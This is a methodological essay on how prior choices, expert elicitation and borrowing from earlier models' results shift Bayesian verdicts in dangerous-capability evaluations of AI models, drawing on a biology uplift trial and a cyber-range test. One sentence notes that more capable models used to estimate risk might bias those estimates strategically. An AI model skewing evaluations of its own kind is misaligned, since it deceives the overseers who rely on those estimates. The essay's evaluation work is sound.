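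### How the prior's influence fades

The prior matters less as trials accumulate. The table shows the most successes a model can have and still be cleared under the 5% rule, again with a 10% threshold.

| Trials | Weight of Beta(1, 19) | Uniform prior | Beta(1, 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | never clears | 0 successes |
| 30 | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 17% | 4 | 6 |
| 300 | 6% | 21 | 22 |

With 100 trials, the verdict still depends on the prior if the model succeeds five or six times. With 300, the two evaluators disagree only if the model succeeds exactly 22 times. But the tests that most resemble real attacks have far fewer than 300 trials.

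Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tested how strong a prior should be when the aim is to predict a system's success rate. They used 79 pairings of an AI system with a benchmark, and their program saw between zero and 31 results before each prediction. They kept the prior means fixed and made the priors worth 0.5, 1, 2, 8 or 32 trials. The priors worth two trials did best, with an average squared error of 0.200, compared with 0.209 for eight trials and 0.229 for 32. (Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.)

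This is some evidence against strong priors, but it may not apply to dangerous capabilities. Ergun and colleagues had tuned their method on the same 79 pairings. Success rates in their source data also averaged about 51%, whereas a developer who wants to clear a model cares about rates near 10% or lower. Even a prior worth two trials can change the verdict near a threshold. With ten trials, moving that prior's mean from 10% to 90% raises the estimated success rate by 13 percentage points.

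### Default priors disagree

A developer might try to avoid the problem by choosing a default prior. The uniform prior is the oldest, and Bayes and Laplace used it in the eighteenth century. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more probability near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. Beta(0, 0) is the extreme case, and it is not strictly a probability distribution because the total area under its curve is infinite.

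These priors give similar answers when there is a reasonable amount of data, including some successes as well as failures, but they differ after ten failures and no successes. The exceedance probability is then 31% under the uniform prior, 14% under Jeffreys, and effectively zero under Beta(0, 0). Winkler and colleagues show that, for symmetric priors between Beta(0, 0) and the uniform, the upper 95% bound on the success rate after ten failures can be anything from almost zero to 23.8%. Beta(0.1, 0.1), for example, carries only as much weight as a fifth of a trial, yet it gives an exceedance probability of about 2%, which is low enough to clear the model.

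This happens because these priors are U-shaped. Before testing, they put half their probability on success rates above 50%, which looks cautious. Ten failures remove almost all the probability at the high end, and most of what remains is the probability the priors already placed near zero.

For a 10% threshold, the uniform prior requires 28 straight failures to clear a model, while the Jeffreys prior requires 18. A model whose success rate is exactly 10% would fail 28 times in a row 5% of the time and 18 times in a row 15% of the time. Both priors are standard defaults, so a developer could switch from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior and roughly triple the chance of clearing a borderline model, without claiming to know anything about it.

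Statisticians draw different conclusions from this. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior to other default priors. Bowyer and colleagues also use it, so that the results alone determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior can give narrower intervals, but warn that the information behind it is usually unavailable or unreliable and that the choice of prior can be arbitrary.

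Winkler and colleagues think default priors are the wrong tool when there are no successes, and would rather have analysts state what they already know. Hardly anyone who studies a rare event believes there is a 50% chance that its probability is above one half. Luettgau and colleagues likewise say that evaluators often cannot defend a uniform prior, because they know how similar models have done and how hard the task is. The BUGS Book goes further and argues that if the choice of vague prior affects the result, there is too little data to support a conclusion by itself, and the analyst shouldn't be trying to use a non-informative prior.

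Much of this disagreement is about purpose. Winkler and colleagues want the most accurate belief for a decision-maker. A developer who clears its own model also has to convince outsiders, who may not share its beliefs. The uniform prior is useful for these outsiders because its verdicts after a run of failures almost match those of the exact test.

A high estimate is not always the cautious one. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when one author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate would have put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using an informative prior. Overestimating the false-positive rate made a real illness look less likely. Similarly, a developer who overestimates an old model's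 success rate will underestimate how much a new model has improved.

The prior also matters less for some questions than for others. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proves that ranking models by their Bayesian estimates under a uniform prior gives the same order as ranking them by their average scores. A default prior can therefore leave a leaderboard unchanged and still determine whether a model is below a threshold. Placing a model at a level of ability is harder with few results. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a uniform prior to place DeepSeek-R1 among six OpenAI models. The placement was stable with 20 questions or more, but with ten or fewer, no position had a probability above 50%.

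### No prior is neutral on every scale

The statistician R. A. Fisher objected to uniform priors because a prior that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another, as Agresti recounts in a history of the subject. The BUGS Book illustrates this with a biased coin. Someone who has "no idea" how often it lands heads might choose a uniform prior for the chance of heads. They presumably have no idea how often it lands heads twice in a row either, but their prior for that is not uniform and favours low values.

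For dangerous capabilities, the obvious second scale is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in many attempts. With 30 attempts, that chance is above 50% whenever the success rate per attempt is above about 2.3%. A uniform prior on the success rate puts 98% of its probability above that threshold. An evaluator who uses this prior to express ignorance is therefore 98% sure, before any testing, that 30 attempts would more likely than not produce at least one success.

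Suppose the evaluator instead expresses ignorance by putting a uniform prior on the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^30. Then p has a Beta(1, 30) distribution, because (1 − p)^30 is also uniform. The prior probability that p exceeds a threshold of 10% per attempt is 0.9^30, or 4.2%, so the evaluator would clear the model without testing it.

A uniform prior on the chance of at least one success in m attempts is the same as a Beta(1, m) prior on the success rate per attempt. A developer can therefore move from a uniform prior on that rate, Beta(1, 1), to the tipping point of b = 19 just by claiming ignorance about whether any of 19 attempts will succeed, instead of whether a single attempt will.

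The Jeffreys prior partly answers Fisher's objection. Jeffreys designed his rule to give equivalent priors whichever scale the analyst starts from, so two analysts who follow it will agree. But the resulting prior still implies definite beliefs, such as a 90% probability that 30 attempts would more likely than not produce at least one success.

The informative priors in the example also look different on this scale. Beta(1, 19) seems reassuring for a single attempt, with a mean success rate of 5%, but it gives a 64% probability that the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts exceeds 50%. Experts who give estimates on one scale should see what those estimates imply on the other.

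### Priors that prevent a model from being cleared

A prior can also favour high success rates. Suppose a model fails 30 trials in a row. With a uniform prior, the exceedance probability is 3.8%, and the developer clears the model. A second evaluator remembers that an older model once completed a similar task, and adds one imagined success. This gives a Beta(2, 1) prior and an exceedance probability of 15.6%, so the second evaluator doesn't clear the model. Clearing it with this prior would take 44 straight failures, 16 more than the 28 needed with the uniform prior.

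A prior can have this effect even if nobody intended it to. In their worked examples, Luettgau and colleagues use priors they call mildly informative, including a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of a model's overall performance. Used by itself for a single success rate, this prior has a 95% range of 12% to 88%, which suits the ordinary benchmarks in their examples. For a dangerous task with a 10% threshold, it makes a success rate below the threshold very unlikely before any trials are run. The exceedance probability is 77% after ten failures and still about 30% after 30.

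This prior is worth only about four trials by Morita and colleagues' method. That figure measures the prior's strength near its mean of 50% and is little guide to how steeply the prior falls off towards zero. A wider prior on the same scale would avoid the problem. The BUGS Book notes that a variance of about 2.7 gives a nearly uniform prior on the success rate.

The effects of default priors can also accumulate across many tasks. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt its own Beta distribution, combines them, and reports that the results remain usable with only a few responses per prompt. But with one trial per task, separate uniform priors can outweigh the data. Suppose a developer tests a model once on each of ten networks, and it fails every time. Each network's posterior is Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 33%, and the exceedance probability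 for the average success rate is over 99.9%. Treating the ten failures as trials of a single success rate gives an exceedance probability of 31%.

By giving each of the ten tasks a separate uniform prior, the developer began the test almost certain that the average success rate was high, because the average of ten independent uniform variables is likely to be close to 50%. Hierarchical models, like those of Luettgau and colleagues, avoid this by letting a failure on one task lower the estimates for the others, but the developer still has to choose a prior for the overall success rate.

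## How is expert judgement turned into a prior, and how accurate has it been?

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a default prior can ask experts what success rate they expect. *elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) presents software for this kind of elicitation and divides the work into four stages. The analyst chooses the experts and the questions, collects the answers, fits a prior to them, and checks the prior with the experts.

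### From one expert's answers to a prior

Suitable experts are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, who thought meaningful estimates need people who understand both current AI systems and the field in question, such as virology or hacking. The participants also discussed using forecasters with good general track records, or language models that play the part of experts, as substitutes.

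The question put to experts has to describe the test precisely. "How likely is the model to break into the network?" leaves out the tools, the number of attempts and the defences. A better version would be "If the testers ran this model 1,000 times on this simulated network, with these tools and no active defenders, what percentage of the attempts would succeed?" Asking about 1,000 attempts also makes chance matter less, because even an expert who is certain that the success rate is 5% would be unsure how many of the next ten attempts will succeed.

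Each expert then gives four numbers without consulting the others: the lowest plausible success rate, the highest, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true rate lies between the two limits. Suppose an expert answers 0.5%, 11% and 4%, with 80% confidence. The Beta(1, 19) distribution fits these answers well, since it puts 80% of its probability between 0.5% and 11% and has a median of 3.6%. This is the prior under which the model is cleared after ten failures in the hypothetical ten-trial test, with an exceedance probability of 4.7%.

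Small ambiguities in the answers can change that verdict. If an expert's best estimate is 5% and the analyst treats it as the mean, the prior is again Beta(1, 19). If the expert meant the median (the value that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below), the prior is Beta(1, 13.5). The exceedance probability after ten failures is then 8.4%, and the developer doesn't clear the model.

Experts are also often overconfident, giving ranges that are too narrow. Suppose the first expert's "80%" ranges contain the truth only half the time. The prior should then put about half its probability between 0.5% and 11%, as Beta(0.4, 4.6) roughly does. This prior carries as much weight as five trials, instead of 20. The exceedance probability is 27% before the test and 6.1% after ten failures, so correcting for overconfidence also prevents the developer from clearing the model.

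In the last stage, the analyst shows the expert what the prior implies. Beta(1, 19), for instance, implies a 66% chance that all ten attempts will fail, and an expert who finds that too high should revise the estimates. Bockting and Bürkner warn that several different priors usually match the expert's answers equally well. They suggest fitting the prior repeatedly from different starting points and reviewing the alternatives with the expert. If some look implausible, the analyst needs to ask more questions.

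### Combining several experts

The best-known protocols differ mainly in how they combine the experts' views. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first write down their own judgements and then discuss them with a facilitator. The group then agrees on a single distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion might reasonably hold. SHELF assigns no numerical weights, so an expert's influence depends on how persuasive they are. To limit overconfidence, the facilitator asks for the plausible limits before any central value, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

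Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, weights experts by how accurately they answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, experts give a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. If only four of an expert's ten ranges contain the right answer, the expert is almost certainly overconfident and gets almost no weight. Someone whose 90% ranges were accurate would do that badly about once in 7,000 times. Among the experts who do well, the method gives more weight to those with narrower ranges.

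For dangerous capabilities, the seed questions could be about unpublished results from earlier evaluations. That would show which experts understand the tests, although an expert who accurately predicts results for last year's models might not do so for a new one.

In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then revise them in private. The analyst averages the revised estimates, usually with equal weights. To limit overconfidence, the analyst asks experts to give a range and say how sure they are that it contains the true value, instead of asking for a range at a preset confidence level such as 90%.

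Averaging experts' priors preserves their disagreement. Suppose one expert's prior is Beta(1, 19) and another's is Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 20%. In an equal-weight average, each prior starts with half the weight. Ten failures are about three times as likely under the first prior, so they raise its weight to 76%. The exceedance probability is still 14% because the second prior gives 42%, whereas the model would have been cleared under the first prior alone.

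Some analysts multiply the experts' distributions together instead, which treats each expert as a separate source of evidence. Suppose five experts have all read the same report and each has a Beta(1, 5) prior. Their average is still Beta(1, 5), and the exceedance probability after ten failures is 21%. Multiplying the five densities counts the report five times. It gives Beta(1, 21) and lowers the exceedance probability to 3.8%, so the developer would clear the model.

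### SaferAI's elicitation workshop

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI models help cybercriminals. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues describe a two-hour online pilot. They invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity, of whom 11 accepted and 7 answered every question.

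The experts considered a criminal group trying to create malware for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had already estimated that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. The organisers presented five hacking exercises, which the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success, assuming that exercise was the hardest one the group's AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per exercise to read the material, make an estimate, discuss it and revise it.

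On average, the experts thought that the models of the time would raise the group's chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

Discussion changed some estimates considerably, with one expert's falling from 75% to 30% on the easiest exercise. But the organisers had split the experts into two groups, which still disagreed. By the fourth exercise, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The first group reasoned that many criminals have weak technical skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second thought that performance on tidy exercises is a poor guide to the messy work of building real malware.

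Both groups had seen the same material, so the gap of about 25 percentage points came from how they interpreted it. If all the experts had met together, they might have settled on one of the two views, and an analyst could have mistaken their agreement for evidence that the view was correct.

The pilot also shows that expert estimates depend heavily on how the questions are posed. Murray and colleagues had to exclude the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. Others asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise consistently or only once. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each exercise because the exercises were in order of difficulty.

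*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's fuller method, which gives experts much more time. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. Experts practise on calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning. The analysts fit a Beta distribution to each expert's estimate of a probability and combine the distributions with equal weights, so disagreements like the one between the two groups widen the combined distribution.

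The researchers also tested whether a specialist would notice bad estimates. They sent a cybersecurity reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had altered along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and noticing a planted error is easier than estimating the correct probability.

### Language models as experts

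Because experts are scarce and slow, SaferAI also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists, each with a detailed invented background, and averaged the answers. The model's estimates were consistent, differing by at most 3.6 percentage points when Murray and colleagues based them on two similar sets of hacking tasks. In an earlier comparison, the simulated experts' answers were close to those of one of two human groups.

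Consistent answers can still be wrong, and simulated experts may all be wrong in the same way. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, compared language models' priors with known answers. For regression problems such as predicting house prices from a building's features, they asked models for a prior on how strongly each feature affects the outcome. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for some problems and Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for most tests.

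The models' errors were highly correlated, at 0.92 to 0.99 between repeated answers, reworded questions and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, because 20 answers with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.05 independent ones, according to the design-effect formula for clustered trials. Multiplying such answers together, as in the example of the five experts, makes the prior narrower without making it more accurate.

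The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable. Ranges that should have contained 95% of the true values contained between 10% and 100% of them, depending on the problem.

On 18 outside problems with 20 data points each, the priors beat the best standard method on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%. They were clearly worse on four, by 9% to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight. The losses were smaller when Zou and Liu used the data, instead of the model's stated uncertainty, to determine how strongly to trust its prior. This would be hard to do in a ten-trial test with no successes, because ten failures contain very little information about how wide the prior should be.

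These figures may not carry over to dangerous capability evaluations, since Zou and Liu did not test priors for success rates. Jackson and colleagues also warn that if developers use language models to predict how dangerous similar models are, the estimates could share the blind spots of the systems under test, and more capable models might bias the estimates strategically.

### The Active Site trial

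Most expert estimates of AI risk concern events that have not happened, so nobody can check them. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the estimates with the results of randomised trials wherever possible. One such trial took place in summer 2025, when models were already doing well on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether such a model could help a novice in a real laboratory.

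Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

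The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, with no instructions beyond the goals and no help from staff, and could try each task as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Together, these tasks represent the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

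Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The models may still have helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues combined results from all five of the study's tasks in a Bayesian analysis and estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

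The trial's planners had assumed that 40.4% of participants would complete the core tasks with language models and 18.8% without. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer participants succeeded, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues think the tasks may have been much harder for novices than pilot tests and consultations with experts had suggested.

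### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

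| Source | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Trial planners' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Virologists, median | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 respondents, median | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, median | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The typical respondent expected language models to more than double the success rate. The virologists, who know the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have found it hard to imagine how little a complete beginner knows. The superforecasters came closest, but their median forecast for people with language models was three times the actual rate.

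The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasts, the same ranking of the three groups appeared more than 75% of the time.

They also scored every respondent on 12 questions about the trial, much as Cooke's method scores experts on seed questions. The best 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, so a strict accuracy rule would have excluded every virologist from the next panel. A single trial is weak evidence for excluding them, and an earlier tournament had a different result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers predictions that 169 people made in 2022. On 38 questions settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

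### The forecasts as priors

To see how these forecasts would have performed as priors, an analyst has to decide how many trials each one is worth. The published medians don't show how confident the respondents were, so the effective sample sizes used here, 10 and 50, are assumptions. For the overall median of 27%, these sizes give priors of Beta(2.7, 7.3) and Beta(13.5, 36.5).

The trial then adds 4 successes and 73 failures. With the weaker prior, the posterior mean is (2.7 + 4)/(10 + 77), or 7.7%. With the stronger prior, the mean is (13.5 + 4)/(50 + 77), or 13.8%, which is more than twice the observed success rate of 5.2%.

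| Source of the prior | Forecast | Posterior mean, prior worth 10 | Posterior mean, prior worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial planners | 40.4% | 9.2% | 19.1% |
| Virologists | 40% | 9.2% | 18.9% |
| All respondents | 27% | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 6.4% | 9.4% |

The effective sample size matters more here than the choice of experts. Even the virologists' forecast does little harm if it counts as only ten trials, while the superforecasters' much better forecast leads to a worse estimate if it counts as 50.

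Suppose a developer set a 10% threshold for the success rate of novices with language models. After 4 successes in 77 attempts, the probability that the rate is above the threshold is about 10% under a uniform prior. It is about 20% under the weaker prior based on the 27% forecast and about 90% under the stronger one. A confident but mistaken forecast would therefore lead the developer to believe that the rate was very likely above the threshold, despite 73 failures.

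Most evaluations of dangerous capabilities have far fewer than 77 trials to correct such a mistake. If only ten novices had used language models, with a 5% success rate, most likely none would have succeeded. The posterior mean would then have been 13.5% with the weaker prior and 22.5% with the stronger one.

An analyst can also check whether a result was surprising enough to cast doubt on the prior. Under Beta(2.7, 7.3), the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people is about 4%. Under Beta(13.5, 36.5), it is about 1 in 1,700, so an analyst who chose that prior should conclude that it was wrong rather than just combine it with the data. This check has little power with ten trials. Even the stronger prior gives about a 6% chance that all ten fail, which many analysts would not consider surprising.

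### When experts expected too little

In the Active Site trial, an expert prior would have made the models look more useful to novices than they were. For a developer deciding whether to clear a model, overestimating the model is safer than underestimating it. But experts have also expected dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they did.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Among other questions, it asked when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems with laboratory experiments. Most respondents did not expect this until after 2030, according to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and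 the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the virologists' average. The result also surprised SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped create the test. It says in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it had not expected to find that models had begun to surpass experts a year earlier.

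The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. A developer who had used the experts' forecasts as a prior in early 2025 would have started out nearly convinced that a model could not yet match that team, a capability the experts associated with a fivefold increase in risk.

These results are consistent with the Active Site trial. Experts underestimated how soon models would answer difficult laboratory questions, but overestimated how much the answers would help beginners with the physical work. Lowering every expert forecast because of the overestimate in the trial would have made the virology forecast less accurate.

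The experts who planned the trial overestimated how many people would complete the core tasks but underestimated how many would grow human cells. They had expected growing cells to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the participants without language models succeeded, as did 69% of those with them.

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities predate these surveys. Google DeepMind's 2024 paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, included forecasts of what language models would be able to do and how they would affect society. As Murray and colleagues point out, it measured the effect on society only indirectly, by asking how likely AI was to appear among the public's top concerns in an opinion poll. Even an accurate forecast of that kind might not help anyone set a prior for a model's success rate.

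### How wide an expert prior should be

Expert forecasts have been both too high and too low, so shifting them up or down is not a reliable correction. Analysts can instead make the prior wide enough to allow for errors as large as past ones.

One way to measure a forecast's error is to compare odds. For novices with language models, the median forecast of 27% means odds of about 0.37 to 1, and the actual success rate of 5.2% means odds of about 0.055 to 1, so the forecast odds were too high by a factor of about 7. The superforecasters' odds were too high by a factor of 3.5 and the planners' by a factor of 12. For participants who used only the internet, the overall median forecast's odds were too high by a factor of about 2.

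Suppose a panel's median estimate for the ten-trial network attack is 5%. The analyst uses a normal distribution on the log-odds of success, centred on the value for 5%, and sets its width according to how accurate they think the panel is. If they believe there is an 80% chance that the panel's odds are within a factor of 2 of the true odds, the 80% range for the success rate runs from 2.6% to 9.5%. For a factor of 7, it runs from 0.7% to 27%.

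After ten failures, the exceedance probability is 3.9% under the first prior and 7.6% under the second, so the developer clears the model only under the first. Because both priors have the same median and come from the same panel, the decision depends on how accurate the analyst thinks the panel is. The forecasts of the Active Site trial suggest that assuming an error of a factor of 2 would be too optimistic for a new kind of test.

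Widening the prior further eventually makes the rule less strict. If the analyst allows for an error of a factor of about 170 in either direction, the exceedance probability falls back to about 4%. This happens because much of the probability now lies very close to zero, as it does with the U-shaped default priors. An analyst who wants a cautious prior therefore has to check the decision it leads to as well as its width.

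Agreement between experts is a poor guide to how wide a prior should be. After the respondents to the Active Site survey learned the results, 65 of them answered a second survey about a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of the people using language models would succeed, and the middle half of the forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%. If an analyst treated that range as the middle half of a Beta prior, the prior would carry as much weight as about 500 trials, more than six times the number of people who used language models in the original study.

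The respondents agreed so closely partly because they had all seen the same result and one another's forecasts. A prior equivalent to 500 trials would make it almost impossible for a second study of the same size to show that newer models had become much more useful. If 20 of 77 people (26%) succeeded, the posterior mean would still be only about 10%.

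## Can results from earlier models supply the prior?

The respondents to the second Active Site survey based their forecasts largely on one earlier result. Evaluators can also use earlier results directly by counting an older model's trials towards the prior for a new one, which statisticians call borrowing. Borrowing doesn't require a panel of experts, and outsiders can check the data behind the prior. But it assumes that the new model will perform much like the old one on the task, and evaluators test new models because they may perform differently.

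### The Zero Energy test

AISI built Zero Energy to be its hardest simulated company network. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulations, but Zero Energy has none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run.

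*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the builders had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Results from an earlier model can supply a very good prior or a very bad one, depending on whether a jump in ability separates the two models. An evaluator who used GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have expected GPT-6.2 Astra to fail, while one who used GPT-6 Astra's would have correctly expected it to succeed. Adding GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes to a uniform prior gives Beta(12, 1), which puts a 99.98% probability on a success rate above 50%.

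Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started much like an attacker who already has a foothold but no login credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

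These details affect which results a later evaluator can use in a prior, because a success rate depends on the test conditions. AISI plans to test the next version of the network from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold in it. The 12 successes are good evidence about attacks that start with a foothold but weaker evidence about attacks that start outside. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures under one token limit may be a poor guide to how a newer model would perform with a larger limit.

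### Counting old trials at a discount

The simplest way to borrow is a power prior, which counts each old trial as a fraction of a new one. The evaluator raises the likelihood of the old results to a power α between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by an initial prior. As *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* explains, α = 0 ignores the old data and α = 1 counts them in full. If the initial prior is Beta(c, d) and the old model had x successes and y failures, the power prior is

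Beta(c + αx, d + αy).

In a hypothetical example based on Zero Energy, an earlier model fails 12 times and a new model succeeds in its first two trials. With a uniform initial prior and α = 1, the prior for the new model is Beta(1, 13). The posterior after the two successes is Beta(3, 13), and the probability of exceeding the 50% threshold is 0.4%. With α = 0, the posterior is Beta(3, 1) and that probability is 87.5%.

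| Weight α | Old failures counted | Exceedance probability after two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 87.5% |
| 1/12 | 1 | 69% |
| 1/4 | 3 | 34% |
| 1/2 | 6 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 12 | 0.4% |

A developer who counted the earlier results at full weight and used the 5% cut-off would clear a model that had broken into the network on both of its attempts. Even if the new model succeeded on 12 out of 12 attempts, the exceedance probability would be only 50%, because the 12 successes would exactly balance the 12 earlier failures.

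The evaluator has to choose α, and *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* says the main criticism of the method is that this choice is difficult. The choice can determine whether the model is cleared in the ten-trial example too. Suppose an older model failed 30 times, a new one has failed ten times, and the threshold is 10%. The exceedance probability is 6.5% with α = 0.5 and 4.7% with α = 0.6, so the developer clears the model only with the larger weight. It would be hard to justify with evidence that an old trial is worth 0.6 of a new one rather than 0.5.

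Evaluators can at least show how much the result depends on α. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials*, which deals with studies that recruit too few children, repeats its analysis with different discounts on the earlier data. For the ten new failures and the 30 older ones, the exceedance probability is 31% with no borrowing, 6.5% with half weight and 1.3% with full weight. Reporting all three lets readers see that the new trials alone do not justify clearing the model.

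### Estimating how much models differ

In a hierarchical model, the data help determine how much results from earlier AI models affect the estimate for a new one. Each AI model's success rate is treated as a draw from a distribution for the whole group, and the group's average and spread are both estimated. This method, called partial pooling, moves the estimate for a new model towards the group average, strongly if earlier models had similar success rates and only a little if they varied a lot.

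For a group that follows a Beta distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the prior for the next model is worth

m(1 − m)/s² − 1

trials. Suppose earlier models averaged 5%. If their success rates had a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, the prior would be worth 20 trials, which is the Beta(1, 19) prior of the ten-trial example. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be worth fewer than four. As with the widest expert priors, weakening the prior this far does not make it stricter. The exceedance probability after ten failures is about 2.8%, lower than with Beta(1, 19).

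Medical statisticians often use hierarchical models to borrow from earlier trials, and these models can discount the earlier data heavily. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) describes a trial of the drug secukinumab that borrowed from 179 placebo patients in eight earlier trials. The resulting prior for the response rate on placebo was Beta(11, 32), which carries as much information as 43 patients, about a quarter of the original number.

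Borrowing earlier results was easier to justify in the secukinumab trial than it is for AI models, because the trial borrowed them for its placebo group, and a placebo is the same treatment from one trial to the next. Using GPT-5.6 Sol's results as a prior for GPT-6.2 Astra is more like using an old drug's results to predict a new drug's.

In AI evaluation, Luettgau and colleagues built their HiBayES software around hierarchical models. One of their worked analyses covers four language models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents at three levels of difficulty. They ran two of the language models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, with different amounts of reasoning to test whether more reasoning helped. Each model had about ten attempts at each task in each setting.

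On most tasks, the AI models succeeded either every time or never. A standard binomial model fits this pattern badly because it assumes that success rates cluster around a typical value. Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model, which allows success rates to vary much more from task to task, had better estimated accuracy on new data than the binomial model. It also beat a version without reasoning effort and difficulty. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks.

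The all-or-nothing pattern makes it risky to base a prior on an earlier model's results. A single missing skill can make an older model fail all 12 trials, and a newer model that has the skill may succeed every time. The 12 failures would suggest a low success rate for the newer model if rates changed gradually. The Zero Energy results look all-or-nothing, although they don't show which skills GPT-5.6 Sol lacked.

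A hierarchical model also needs a prior for how much the AI models differ. In a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior with a 95% probability that the standard deviation between models is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Near a success rate of 50%, a change of 0.2 is about five percentage points. A jump from 5% to 95% is a change of 5.9 on the same scale.

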